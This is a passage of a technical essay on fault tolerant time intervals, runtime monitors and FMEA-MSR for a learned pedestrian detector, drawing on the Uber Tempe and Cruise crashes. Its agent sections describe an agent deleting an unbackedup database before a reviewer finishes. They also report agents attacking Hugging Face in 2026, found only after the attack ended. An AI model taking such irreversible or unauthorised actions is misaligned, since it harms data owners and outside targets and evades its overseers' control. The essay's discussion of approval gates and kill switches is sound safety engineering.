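*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019) found that ISO 26262 requires teams to identify the FTTI and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. The guideline volume that ISO published in December 2018 has about three pages on the subject, including a timing model for one example control system. Denomme and colleagues propose a process for the whole development in which engineers identify the timing constraints and turn them into requirements that prevent a violation of the safety goal. For the pedestrian detector, this could mean setting separate time limits for the monitor, the data connection and the brakes.

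The end of the interval is harder to determine than its beginning, at least for a hardware fault. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) write in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazardous event starts. They propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100 at each moment, based on distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and other factors. Engineers set a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, inject the fault and measure how long the score takes to exceed the threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its FTTI.

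This makes results easier to reproduce, but choosing the threshold still requires some judgement. The method also requires a fault that engineers can inject at a known time. For the pedestrian detector, the team could run a simulation in which the network works correctly, then delete the pedestrian from its output at a chosen moment.

### When the clock starts for a learned component

AIAG's corrected text describes the FTTI both as the time from the fault to the hazard and as how long malfunctioning behaviour can last before the hazard. The two are almost the same for a memory cell, which breaks at a particular moment, but they can differ by years for the network, which has had its weakness with umbrellas since training. The team could start measuring at release, at the triggering input or at the first harmful output.

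In the fleet of 100,000 cars described earlier, the umbrella weakness causes the first miss on average 17 hours after release, whereas a single car would go about 190 years without one. The maker can use these figures to help decide how urgently to find and correct such weaknesses, but not to determine how quickly a monitor must react once a woman has stepped off the kerb.

Starting the interval at the triggering input gives a result in seconds, but a trigger often has several parts that begin at different times. For example, it may have been getting dark for half an hour and raining for ten minutes when a woman steps into the road. The team may need to study many missed detections before it knows which of these conditions matter.

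Detecting the early parts of a trigger is still useful. Köhler and Bertsche discuss dormant faults, such as a weak battery that causes a failure only when the driver swerves while other equipment is drawing a lot of power. A slow check may find the weak battery before this happens. Similarly, a monitor that recognises rain at dusk could make the car slow down before anyone steps into the road.

**Counting can start at the first harmful output.** In the example, this is the first image in which the woman is in the car's path but the network's list is empty. A program can find this image in a labelled recording even if the reason for the miss is unknown. The same rule works if the cause is a broken memory cell or a bug, and it matches the part of AIAG's text that refers to malfunctioning behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also count from the moment when the network stops detecting the object.

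The first harmful output therefore gives the most usable deadline, with two adjustments. A single miss does no harm if the network reports the woman in the next image, so the team should count from the first image in an unbroken series of misses. The team should also subtract the age of the image, because at 10 images a second the woman may have been visible for up to 0.1 s before the camera captured her, and the network then needs time to produce its output.

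### Two deadlines for the pedestrian detector

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 m to stop once the brakes act fully. The braking force takes 0.3 s to build up, and any slowing during that time is ignored for simplicity. The team compares two cases. In one, a woman becomes visible 40 m ahead, and in the other, she steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead. The network misses her from the start in both cases.

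| | Visible at 40 m | Visible at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before full braking must act | 27.9 m | 7.9 m |
| Time until full braking must act | 2.0 s | 0.57 s |
| Time until the alarm is due | 1.7 s | 0.27 s |
| Alarm after five suspicious images | 0.4 to 0.5 s | 0.4 to 0.5 s |
| Can the car stop in time? | Yes | No |

The times start when she becomes visible, so they already include any wait for the next image. The hazardous event here begins at the last moment when full braking can prevent a collision. If the team instead chose the collision itself, which happens after 2.9 s in the 40 m case, it would calculate an alarm deadline of 2.6 s, and the brakes would reach full force just as the car hit her.

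In the 20 m case, the monitor can wait for two images, which takes 0.2 s at most, but not reliably for three. Even two are too many if the network and monitor together need 0.08 s to process an image. An alarm after 0.5 s misses the deadline, but the car then hits the woman at about 26 km/h instead of 50, which may save her life.

The FTTI is a minimum, so if the operating domain includes people who appear at 20 m, the team has to design for 0.57 s rather than 2.0 s. If someone appears closer than 16.2 m, even an immediate alarm is too late to prevent the collision. The team must therefore state the shortest distance at which it claims the monitor works, or reduce the car's speed where people could step out closer than that. At 30 km/h, the monitor must raise the alarm for a woman 20 m ahead within 1.6 s, which is almost six times as long as it has at 50 km/h.

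### Why monitors wait for several images

A monitor that reacts to every suspicious image would raise far too many false alarms. At 10 images a second, it checks 36,000 images an hour, so if it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. The team might therefore set the monitor to raise an alarm only after five suspicious images in a row.

If false flags were independent, this rule would almost eliminate false alarms, because the chance of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. But successive images look alike, so a shadow that causes a false flag in one image will probably cause another in the next. The table keeps the rate of false flags at 1 per cent of normal images and varies only the chance that one false flag follows another.

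| Chance that the next image is also flagged | Separate series of false flags per hour | Series that reach five images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 356 | 1 in 280,000 hours |
| 50% | 180 | 11 per hour |
| 90% | 36 | 24 per hour |

If a false flag has a 90 per cent chance of repeating in the next image, false flags come in series of 10 on average, and about two thirds of the series last for at least five images. Waiting for five flagged images in a row then delays detection by 0.4 s and removes only about a third of the false alarms. The team can measure how long these series last in recordings of ordinary driving before it decides how long the monitor should wait.

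Waiting can also cause the monitor to miss real failures. If it has an 80 per cent chance of flagging each image of a missed pedestrian, independently of the others, it has only a 33 per cent chance of flagging all of the first five. A rule that requires three flags in five images would detect the failure 94 per cent of the time, but it would raise more false alarms.

*LSRE* (2025) shows the benefit of such a filter in a driving simulator. Its monitor looks for situations that break safety rules. In 30 minutes of normal driving, the monitor wrongly flagged 8.29 per cent of images without a filter and 0.98 per cent with one. At 10 images a second, 0.98 per cent would still be about 350 flagged images an hour. There could be far fewer separate alarms, but a rate per image doesn't show how often a car would brake for no reason.

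### Predicting failures seconds ahead

A monitor would have more time if it could recognise a dangerous situation before the network failed. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presented an early attempt at this, called SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal driving reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately, so a growing reconstruction error serves as a warning. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving and uses it to set the alarm threshold for a given false-alarm rate.

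In 72 simulations with changes such as nightfall, rain and snow, SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 s ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions. Six seconds would be ample for the pedestrian detector, but that is the longest warning time, and a team needs to know how often the warning comes early enough. Rain and darkness can also build up gradually, whereas a woman who steps out from behind a van gives a monitor no such warning unless the conditions were already unusual.

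*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) criticises SelfOracle for ignoring what happens inside the driving network. A later method, ThirdEye, uses heatmaps from inside the network, but calculating them while the car is moving takes a lot of computing power. Any extra calculation uses up some of the time that the early warning was meant to gain.

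More recent studies report warning times in greater detail. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) predicts when other drivers will change lanes, with a threshold that allows a false alarm in 5 per cent of the recordings without a lane change. It distinguishes between how long before the event the alarm first comes on and how long the alarm stays on without interruption. Suppose an alarm for a missed pedestrian first comes on 1.5 s before full braking must act, then stops, and returns 0.2 s before. A car that brakes at the first alarm will stop in time, but one that ignores interrupted alarms won't, because its brakes need 0.3 s to act.

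The study also reports the share of lane changes predicted at least a given number of seconds ahead. This format is good for any runtime monitor, because the team can insert the time its own system needs to react. *BATON* (2026) applies the same idea to switches between manual and automated driving in recordings of everyday journeys. At one false alarm an hour, the best models predicted 28 per cent of the switches in the easiest test set-up, 7 per cent in another and 2 per cent in the hardest. In the easiest set-up, the share fell to 24 per cent for warnings at least 2 s ahead and to 12 per cent for at least 3 s.

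*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead its monitor predicts and found that the monitor reacts too late when it predicts only one or two. Looking further ahead did not always increase false rejections on drives without faults, where the rate rose from 1 per cent with one step to 11 per cent with six but was 2 per cent with eight. The paper recommends four steps, which had a rate of 8 per cent, as the best compromise. The evidence for any particular number of steps is thin, because all the success rates on these drives are multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting.

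Few studies test whether a car can react in time. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a small network that estimates whether a driving system's planned path will lead to a collision. In simulated emergencies, the car braked to a standstill whenever the estimated risk was high, which reduced the collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. This result reflects both detection and reaction, so an alarm that came too late to prevent a collision did not count as a success.

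However, these scenarios were all dangerous, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary traffic. With the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, 95 per cent of the alarms in the simulator were correct, but about half of all samples there led to a collision. On recordings of real drives, between 46.5 and 63.1 per cent of the alarms were correct, depending on the driving system, so a car that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

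Forecasts that are too unreliable for braking can still help with testing before release, when there is no deadline and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses predicted risk to choose which parts of a simulated drive to test more thoroughly. Across two driving systems, the failure rate in the tests it selected was 38 per cent higher than with SelfOracle and 129 per cent higher than with random selection.

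### Actions that nobody can undo

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Suppose an agent cleaning up a company's storage issues a command to delete a customer database that has no backup. The command takes 50 ms. A second model reviews the agent's commands but needs 2 s for each. If it starts its review when the command starts, it raises the alarm 1.95 s after the data are gone. A late alarm in the car still reduces the speed of the impact, but here it prevents none of the data loss.

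The first harmful output is the delete command, so the FTTI is at most 50 ms. The team doesn't have to make the reviewer 40 times faster, though, because software, unlike a car approaching a pedestrian, can hold back an action until the check is complete. If the command runs only after the reviewer approves it, the 2 s review delays the work but is no longer a safety problem.

Pan and colleagues recommend such a barrier, built from independent policy gates that the agent cannot waive, along with a list of actions that need human confirmation. They also count escalating a problem too late as a failure in itself. For the database, the gate must stay closed if the reviewer crashes or does not answer. It must also pass on exactly the command the reviewer approved and check that the command still refers to the same data. Otherwise, another program could move a live database into a folder after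 the reviewer has approved the folder's deletion.

Checking every command in advance can be slow. If a task involves 200 commands, reviewing each one for 2 s adds almost seven minutes. If only five are irreversible and the gate holds back only those, the delay is 10 s. The team then depends on its list of irreversible actions being complete. Renaming a file, for example, looks harmless but may overwrite another file.

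The team can also lengthen the interval by making an action reversible for a while. If the storage system keeps deleted databases for 30 days, a nightly review is early enough to restore them. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for a minute, a reviewer that needs 2 s has time to stop one. This works only if the agent has no permission to erase the stored copies or send the held messages itself.

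## What makes a reaction safe

An alarm prevents harm only if four conditions hold:

- **Receiver:** something or someone receives the alarm and can act on it.
- **Safer action:** the situation offers an action that is safer than carrying on, and the system chooses it.
- **Independence:** neither the choice of action nor its execution depends on the component that has failed.
- **Time:** the action takes full effect before the harm occurs.

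Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the network misses the woman under the umbrella. If the alarm only goes into a log file, nothing responds to it. If the car tries to steer around her, it needs her position, which it gets from the network that missed her. If the car alerts the driver to brake, the driver may have too little time.

All four conditions have to hold in the same scene. If each holds in 90 per cent of alarms and they fail independently, all four hold in only 66 per cent. Without independence, the share can range from 60 per cent, if they always fail in different scenes, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together.

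### Five reactions and their limits

A reaction is meant to bring the system to a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk. For driverless cars, the usual term is "minimal risk condition". A 2018 Arizona order defines this as a low-risk mode in which the car achieves a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car stops, since stopping on a railway crossing can be deadly.

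| Reaction | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the function off | A system that is safe without it | The function was the protection |
| Continue with limits, such as a lower speed | A warning before the dangerous moment | The pedestrian is already in the road |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Reliable information of its own, and an early switch | Both controllers use the same wrong input |
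| Stop the vehicle | Working brakes and a suitable place | Someone is under the car, or traffic is close behind |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive person and several seconds | The person is distracted or the alert comes late |

**Switching off** works for the power steering described earlier, because the driver can still turn the wheel when a relay cuts the motor's power. But switching off a pedestrian detector protects the woman under the umbrella no better than letting it report an empty road.

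**Continuing with limits** is often the best response to an early warning. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, used it alongside several kinds of stop in a scale of five degraded states. The engineering firm Exponent reproduces the scale in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In the mildest state, the car finishes its shift before going for service. In the next, it completes its trip under stricter driving limits and returns to base. A more serious malfunction makes it pull over at the roadside. If it loses part of its main driving system, a secondary system slows it gradually and steers it away from places such as junctions. If it loses the main system completely, it stops quickly in its lane.

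The scale ranks malfunctions by how well the car can still drive. Failing to detect a pedestrian might not trigger any of these states, because all the equipment may be working.

**Switching to a simpler controller** is the idea behind the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time. Beside it is a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a small decision program switches to it while it can still keep the system safe. In the example, the simple controller could apply full braking whenever radar reports an obstacle in the car's path at a distance below

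v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act fully and a the deceleration. With 0.1 s for the radar check, 0.3 s for the brakes and 8 m/s², the limit is 17.6 m at 50 km/h and 7.7 m at 30 km/h. Waiting any longer would mean switching to a controller that can no longer prevent the collision.

The decision program also needs correct information. If it takes the pedestrian's position from the network's list, it never switches to the braking controller when the network misses her, however carefully engineers have verified that controller. Radar doesn't depend on the network, but it may report a metal plate in the road as an obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily.

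### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
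| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 72 km/h | The classification changes between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | The system predicts an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | The system predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
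| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; the system plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The small drop in speed before the alert came from a planned right turn, not from a reaction to the woman. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The sensors registered her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. The car was about 74 m from the point of collision 3.9 s before impact. Steady braking at 2.7 m/s², a third of what the running example assumes, would have stopped the car in that distance.

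When the system finally detected the emergency, its design suppressed the reaction for another second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the system did not alert her when the second began.

The system also limited deceleration from automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, reaching maximum braking takes 1.4 s, longer than the 1.2 s that remained. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the system would not apply it just to reduce the impact speed.

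Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. If it had started braking at that rate immediately, with 0.3 s for the braking to build up, it would have hit her at roughly 31 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, a fallback independent of Uber's software. In a simulation by Volvo, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the scene on a test track, where a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

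This fallback was off whenever Uber's system was on. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and nobody had designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems, as a Simplex design requires. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking active.

The system's reaction therefore met neither the receiver condition nor the time condition. A safer action was available for several seconds, but the system relied on an operator who was looking down, and it alerted her too late for almost anything to help. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also concluded that the pedestrian's decision to cross was unsafe and possibly due to drugs.

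Uber later stopped discarding earlier positions when a classification changed, gradually removed the suppression, and allowed braking even when it could only soften an impact. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its new software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 s before the original impact.

### How long a person needs

The Tempe recordings include a successful handover on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging and she took manual control 3 s later. Before the crash itself, she returned her eyes to the road about 1 s before impact and braked about 1.7 s after looking up. These are two measurements from one person, but they show how much a person's initial attention matters, because drawing it back to the road takes time before the hands or feet can move.

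For comparison, Exponent cites older studies in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 s on average to respond to expected hazards. Responses to unexpected hazards at night took about 2 to 3 s. Those people were already driving, so a team should not use the figures as takeover times for someone who has been supervising an automatic system.

In the running example, a 3 s takeover is too slow in both scenes. With a woman 40 m ahead, the alarm must come within 1.7 s even if the car brakes automatically. If the monitor takes 0.5 s, the person taking over takes 3 s and the brakes take 0.3 s, the car travels 53 m before full braking and another 12 m while stopping, so the woman must be visible from at least 65 m away.

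A person may also have stopped paying attention long before the alarm. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in automatic mode. That evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 s straight. Uber required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but rarely used its recordings to check whether they did. Fortune reports that the company had also reduced the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash.

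The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the Uber crash or make it less severe. A team that relies on handover therefore has to monitor the person as well as the network, and needs another reaction for when that person doesn't respond. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

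### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing gives the sequence relative to the moment when the Cruise car touched her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
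| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a first stop, for less than 0.1 s |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It reaches its final position |

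Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 12 km/h.

The first collision may have been unavoidable. Exponent calculated that, to avoid it, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 s before contact, and she landed in its lane only at that moment. The car could have reacted earlier only if it had anticipated that the collision next to it could throw her into its path, which its planning did not consider. Braking after she landed could still have reduced the impact speed.

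The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software selected either an emergency stop or a less severe response, in which the car moved to the outermost lane before stopping. The choice depended partly on where the car had been hit. The software located the impact using object tracking from just before contact, when the laser sensors used for tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and selected the less severe response.

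Two more errors kept the car from staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. Her legs also remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

The car's hardware diagnostics eventually ended the manoeuvre. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the system put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The diagnostics had in effect detected the consequences of a wrong judgement about the scene, but only 4 s after the car began to move again.

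This crash failed the independence and safer-action conditions. The car detected the collision and stopped within 1.8 s, so the alarm had a receiver and the first reaction was quick. But the car then relied on the tracking that had just lost the woman to choose its next action, and that action caused further harm when staying still would have been safer.

A more cautious design would keep the car still after any collision with a person until an independent check finds nobody under or beside it. This could block a lane for several minutes, which has its own risks. But Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

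Every car with the same software could have done the same, so the warning also concerned the rest of the fleet. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to the law firm's report in Cruise's filing, yet the company did not point it out in those meetings. It tried to show a video instead, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for this lack of disclosure, as Cruise acknowledges in its statement. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and it cut its workforce by 24 per cent (Koopman, 2024).

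### When there was nothing to react to

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Suppose the car in the running example brakes at 8 m/s² although the road ahead is empty, while another car follows 13.9 m behind, one second away at 50 km/h. If the driver behind starts to brake equally hard 1.5 s later, she hits the first car at about 38 km/h.

Rear-end collisions were the most common kind in Uber's records. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automatic mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The list shows how exposed these cars were to such collisions, but not how much harm false alarms caused, because it does not include how many of the collisions followed unnecessary braking.

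A team can compare the two risks. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, H the harm that braking prevents if it is, and h the average harm that braking causes if it isn't. Braking reduces the expected harm when p·H is greater than (1 − p)·h, which means:

p > h / (H + h)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as the average unnecessary emergency stop, the car should brake on an alarm when more than about 0.1 per cent of alarms are correct. Even this low threshold can be hard to reach because harmful misses are rare. With one encounter a week and one umbrella miss in 10,000 encounters, a monitor that catches 40 per cent of these misses raises one correct alarm in 25,000 weeks of driving. If it also raises one false alarm a week, only 0.004 per cent of its alarms are correct, and emergency braking does more harm than good. The team has to reduce the false alarms or choose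 a gentler reaction.

Gentle braking lowers h and gains time. In the scene where the woman appears 20 m ahead, the car hits her at about 26 km/h if it waits for five suspicious images before braking. If it starts slowing at 2 m/s² after the first suspicious image and brakes fully after the fifth, it hits her at about 19 km/h. If later images are no longer suspicious, the car releases the brakes. Even 1.5 s of gentle braking shortens the gap to the car behind by only about 2 m.

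Uber's suppression handled the same uncertainty by delaying braking for a second. NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable from a technical perspective, since a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a system that would not brake hard if it could no longer avoid the crash, in a car with no other automatic protection switched on.

### Stopping software agents

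A software agent can often reach a safe state by doing nothing. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a person to review the case. They also recommend operating rules for when an agent must stop or ask for help, and they list kill switches among the controls.

Stopping an agent can cause damage if it interrupts a task halfway. If an agent moving a database is stopped after deleting part of the original but before finishing the copy, neither version is complete. The team can avoid this by making the agent finish and check the copy before it deletes anything. A kill switch must also work without the agent's cooperation, for example by withdrawing the agent's access to other systems, and must stop any other agents it has started.

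None of this helps if the alarm comes after the harm. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, and moved to contain them that day. The attack had ended seven days earlier, so containment could only prevent further attacks.

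## Recording both kinds of detection in one analysis

The team in the running example records its tests in the design FMEA and its runtime monitor in the supplement, FMEA-MSR. According to VDA, FMEA-MSR follows the same seven steps as the design FMEA and adds something to most of them. For the pedestrian detector, the steps could look like this:

1. **Planning:** the team adds the conditions of customer operation, such as town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk.
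2. **Structure:** it adds the systems around the detector, including the radar, the brakes and the driver.
3. **Functions:** it adds "raise an alarm when the network misses a pedestrian" and "brake after an alarm".
4. **Failures:** it links each miss to the effect without a response and to the effect with one.
5. **Risk:** it rates how often the failure occurs in use and how well the car detects it and responds.
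6. **Optimisation:** it adds safeguards where these ratings are poor.
7. **Documentation:** it records the results together with the monitoring concept.

In the fifth step, frequency (F) replaces occurrence (O), and monitoring (M) replaces detection (D). VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), which presents a draft of the handbook, defines F as the likelihood of the cause "in relevant operating situations during the design life of the vehicle". The learned component's weakness with umbrellas is present in every car all the time, so a team that treats the weakness itself as the cause would have to enter the worst frequency in every row. Rating how often driving conditions trigger the weakness is more useful. A network that certainly has the weakness can then have a poor O but a good F in a city where it hardly ever rains.

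Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* advises that a design without monitoring and response components doesn't need the supplement. Skipping it would be a mistake for a pedestrian detector, because seeing a row that records the missing monitor may persuade the team to add one.

### When a response makes the effect milder

In the power-steering example, cutting the motor's power in time leaves the driver with heavier steering instead of a wheel that turns by itself. The self-turning wheel has a severity of 10, while heavier steering would probably be a 7 on the draft's scale, the rating for a degraded essential function. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* (Chiyedu Rajasimha, Arjun and Gowdra Chandrashekhar, 2022) proposes FMEA-MSR as part of the evidence that such a system's diagnostics and actuators can keep it in a compliant state.

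The handbook calls a diagram that contains both effects a hybrid failure net. Ansys, which sells FMEA software, notes that the milder effect's severity determines the action priority when M is 1, the best rating. This condition is important because a team that enters the milder severity when M is 5 assumes that the response always works, although the monitoring rating indicates that it sometimes doesn't.

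Emergency braking may not lower the severity. Even if the car stops before it reaches the woman, another car may hit it from behind, and the draft's description of severity 10 includes danger to other vehicles.

### The monitoring scale and the rule for M = 10

The table combines the 2018 draft with corrections from the Japanese Standards Association's errata sheet for the published handbook. The corrections affect the rows for 10 and 5, and the name "reliable" for M = 1 also comes from the sheet. The other rows follow the draft, so a team should take their exact wording from a corrected copy of the handbook.

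| M | What the system or the driver achieves in operation |
|---|---|
| 10 | Not effective: no monitoring, or monitoring and response do not occur within the FTTI |
| 9 | Almost never detects the failure in relevant conditions; the response may not reliably come in time |
| 8 | Detects it in very few relevant conditions; the response may not always come in time |
| 7 | Low probability of detecting it or responding in time |
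| 6 | Detects it and responds in many operating conditions |
| 5 | Detects it and responds within the FTTI in very many operating conditions |
| 4 | Detects it and responds in most operating conditions |
| 3 | Detects it automatically and responds in time with high probability |
| 2 | Always does so in all relevant operating conditions |
| 1 | Reliable: always does so in any operating condition |

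The rule for M = 10 covers the response as well as the alarm. In the scene where the woman appears 20 m ahead, full braking must act within 0.57 s. The monitor raises its alarm after at most 0.5 s, but the brakes need another 0.3 s, so the response comes too late and M is 10. The draft's criterion for 10 mentioned only detection, so before the correction a team could have argued for a 9.

The corrected handbook also requires the team to determine the fault handling time interval (FHTI) and the FTTI before rating M. It refers to Annex D of ISO 26262's hardware part for the effectiveness of the monitoring. That annex helps with a damaged memory cell, but the team has to measure coverage itself for wrong predictions.

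### The running example in both worksheets

Suppose the team improves the monitor by having it compare the network's list with radar. It now detects 90 per cent of harmful misses, including those of partly hidden people, but still waits for five suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm. If the alarm is early enough, braking prevents the collision in 95 per cent of cases.

| | Design FMEA | FMEA-MSR, visible at 40 m | FMEA-MSR, visible at 20 m |
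|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Pedestrian not reported | Pedestrian not reported | Pedestrian not reported |
| Cause | Too few partly hidden people in the training set | Network meets a partly hidden person at dusk | Network meets a partly hidden person at dusk |
| Effect without a response | Car hits her (S = 10) | Car hits her (S = 10) | Car hits her (S = 10) |
| How likely | O = 10 | F = 5 | F = 5 |
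| Control | First attempt at an umbrella test, on the approved design | Monitor and automatic braking | Monitor and automatic braking |
| Time needed and available | No time limit | 0.8 s of 2.0 s | 0.8 s of 0.57 s |
| Effect with the response | Not applicable | Car stops in time | Car hits her at about 26 km/h |
| Rating of the control | D = 8 | M = 5 | M = 10 |

The design row keeps its D of 8, and O is 10 because the detector is new. An F of 5 means the cause "may occur occasionally". With one encounter a week for 15 years and one umbrella miss in 10,000 encounters, about 1 car in 13 has such a miss during its life. If the team had no traffic data, F would be 10, the draft's rating for an unknown frequency.

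At 40 m, the car detects the miss and prevents the collision in 86 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.95). The draft's monitoring scale has no percentages, but "very many operating conditions" is a reasonable description of this result. At 20 m, the same monitor gets a 10. This rating doesn't reflect the lower impact speed, so the team should record that benefit in the row, even though it doesn't change M.

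If a single operating row covered both distances, M would have to be 10 because the FTTI is a minimum, and the reader would not learn that the monitor works well at 40 m. Including only the 40 m row would leave out the monitor's failure at 20 m.

The draft gives all three rows high priority, but they need different work. The design row needs a better test and more varied training data. In the 20 m row, the car could slow to 30 km/h where people may step out from behind vans. That would leave 1.9 s before the car must brake fully, and M could improve to 5. In the 40 m row, the priority would stay high even with an M of 2, because in the draft good monitoring does not make up for a severe failure that occurs too often. The team also has to lower F, for example by retraining the network.

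FMEA-MSR also needs a row for unnecessary emergency braking on an empty road, which has a severity of 10 because it can cause a crash. The only false alarms in the draft are nuisance warnings, which have a severity of 2 or 3 and a low priority.

### A combined estimate

If the team also wants to estimate how many harmful misses remain after both tests and monitoring, it can use an event tree. As VDA describes the method, an analyst starts with an undesired event, adds each protective barrier in turn, and follows what happens if the barrier works or fails.

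Suppose an early version of the network would cause a harmful miss in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and testing with repair removes 95 per cent of these misses. The monitor detects 90 per cent of the rest. Of the misses it detects, 70 per cent are detected early enough, and braking prevents the harm in 95 per cent of those cases. Timely coverage, the share of harmful failures that the system detects in time and handles successfully, is then:

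0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 60 per cent

| | Harmful misses per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Before testing and repair | 100 |
| After testing and repair | 5 |
| Of these: no alarm | 0.50 |
| Alarm too late | 1.35 |
| Alarm in time, but the reaction fails | 0.16 |
| Harm prevented | 2.99 |

About 2 harmful misses per 100,000 encounters remain. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each have one encounter a week, that is about 100 a year.

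Late alarms cause two thirds of the remaining harm. At 50 km/h, the monitor and brakes together need up to 0.8 s, so the car can stop only for people who become visible at least 23 m away. The share of detected misses that are detected in time, 70 per cent here, therefore depends largely on the streets. It might be 40 per cent with the same software in a district with many parked vans. A faster monitor would help more than a more sensitive one. If 90 per cent of the detected misses were detected in time, about 1.2 harmful misses per 100,000 encounters would remain. If the monitor detected 99 per cent of all misses, with no change in timing, about 1.7 would remain.

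The estimate assumes that the monitor is running. *DPN* (2020) compares monitors for a brake warning contact, the least reliable of which has a failure rate of 10,000 FIT. If failures last 24 hours on average, as the paper assumes, that monitor is out of order about 0.02 per cent of the time. If nobody noticed when it failed, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that it had stopped working by the end of a year.

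### Why the two percentages don't simply multiply

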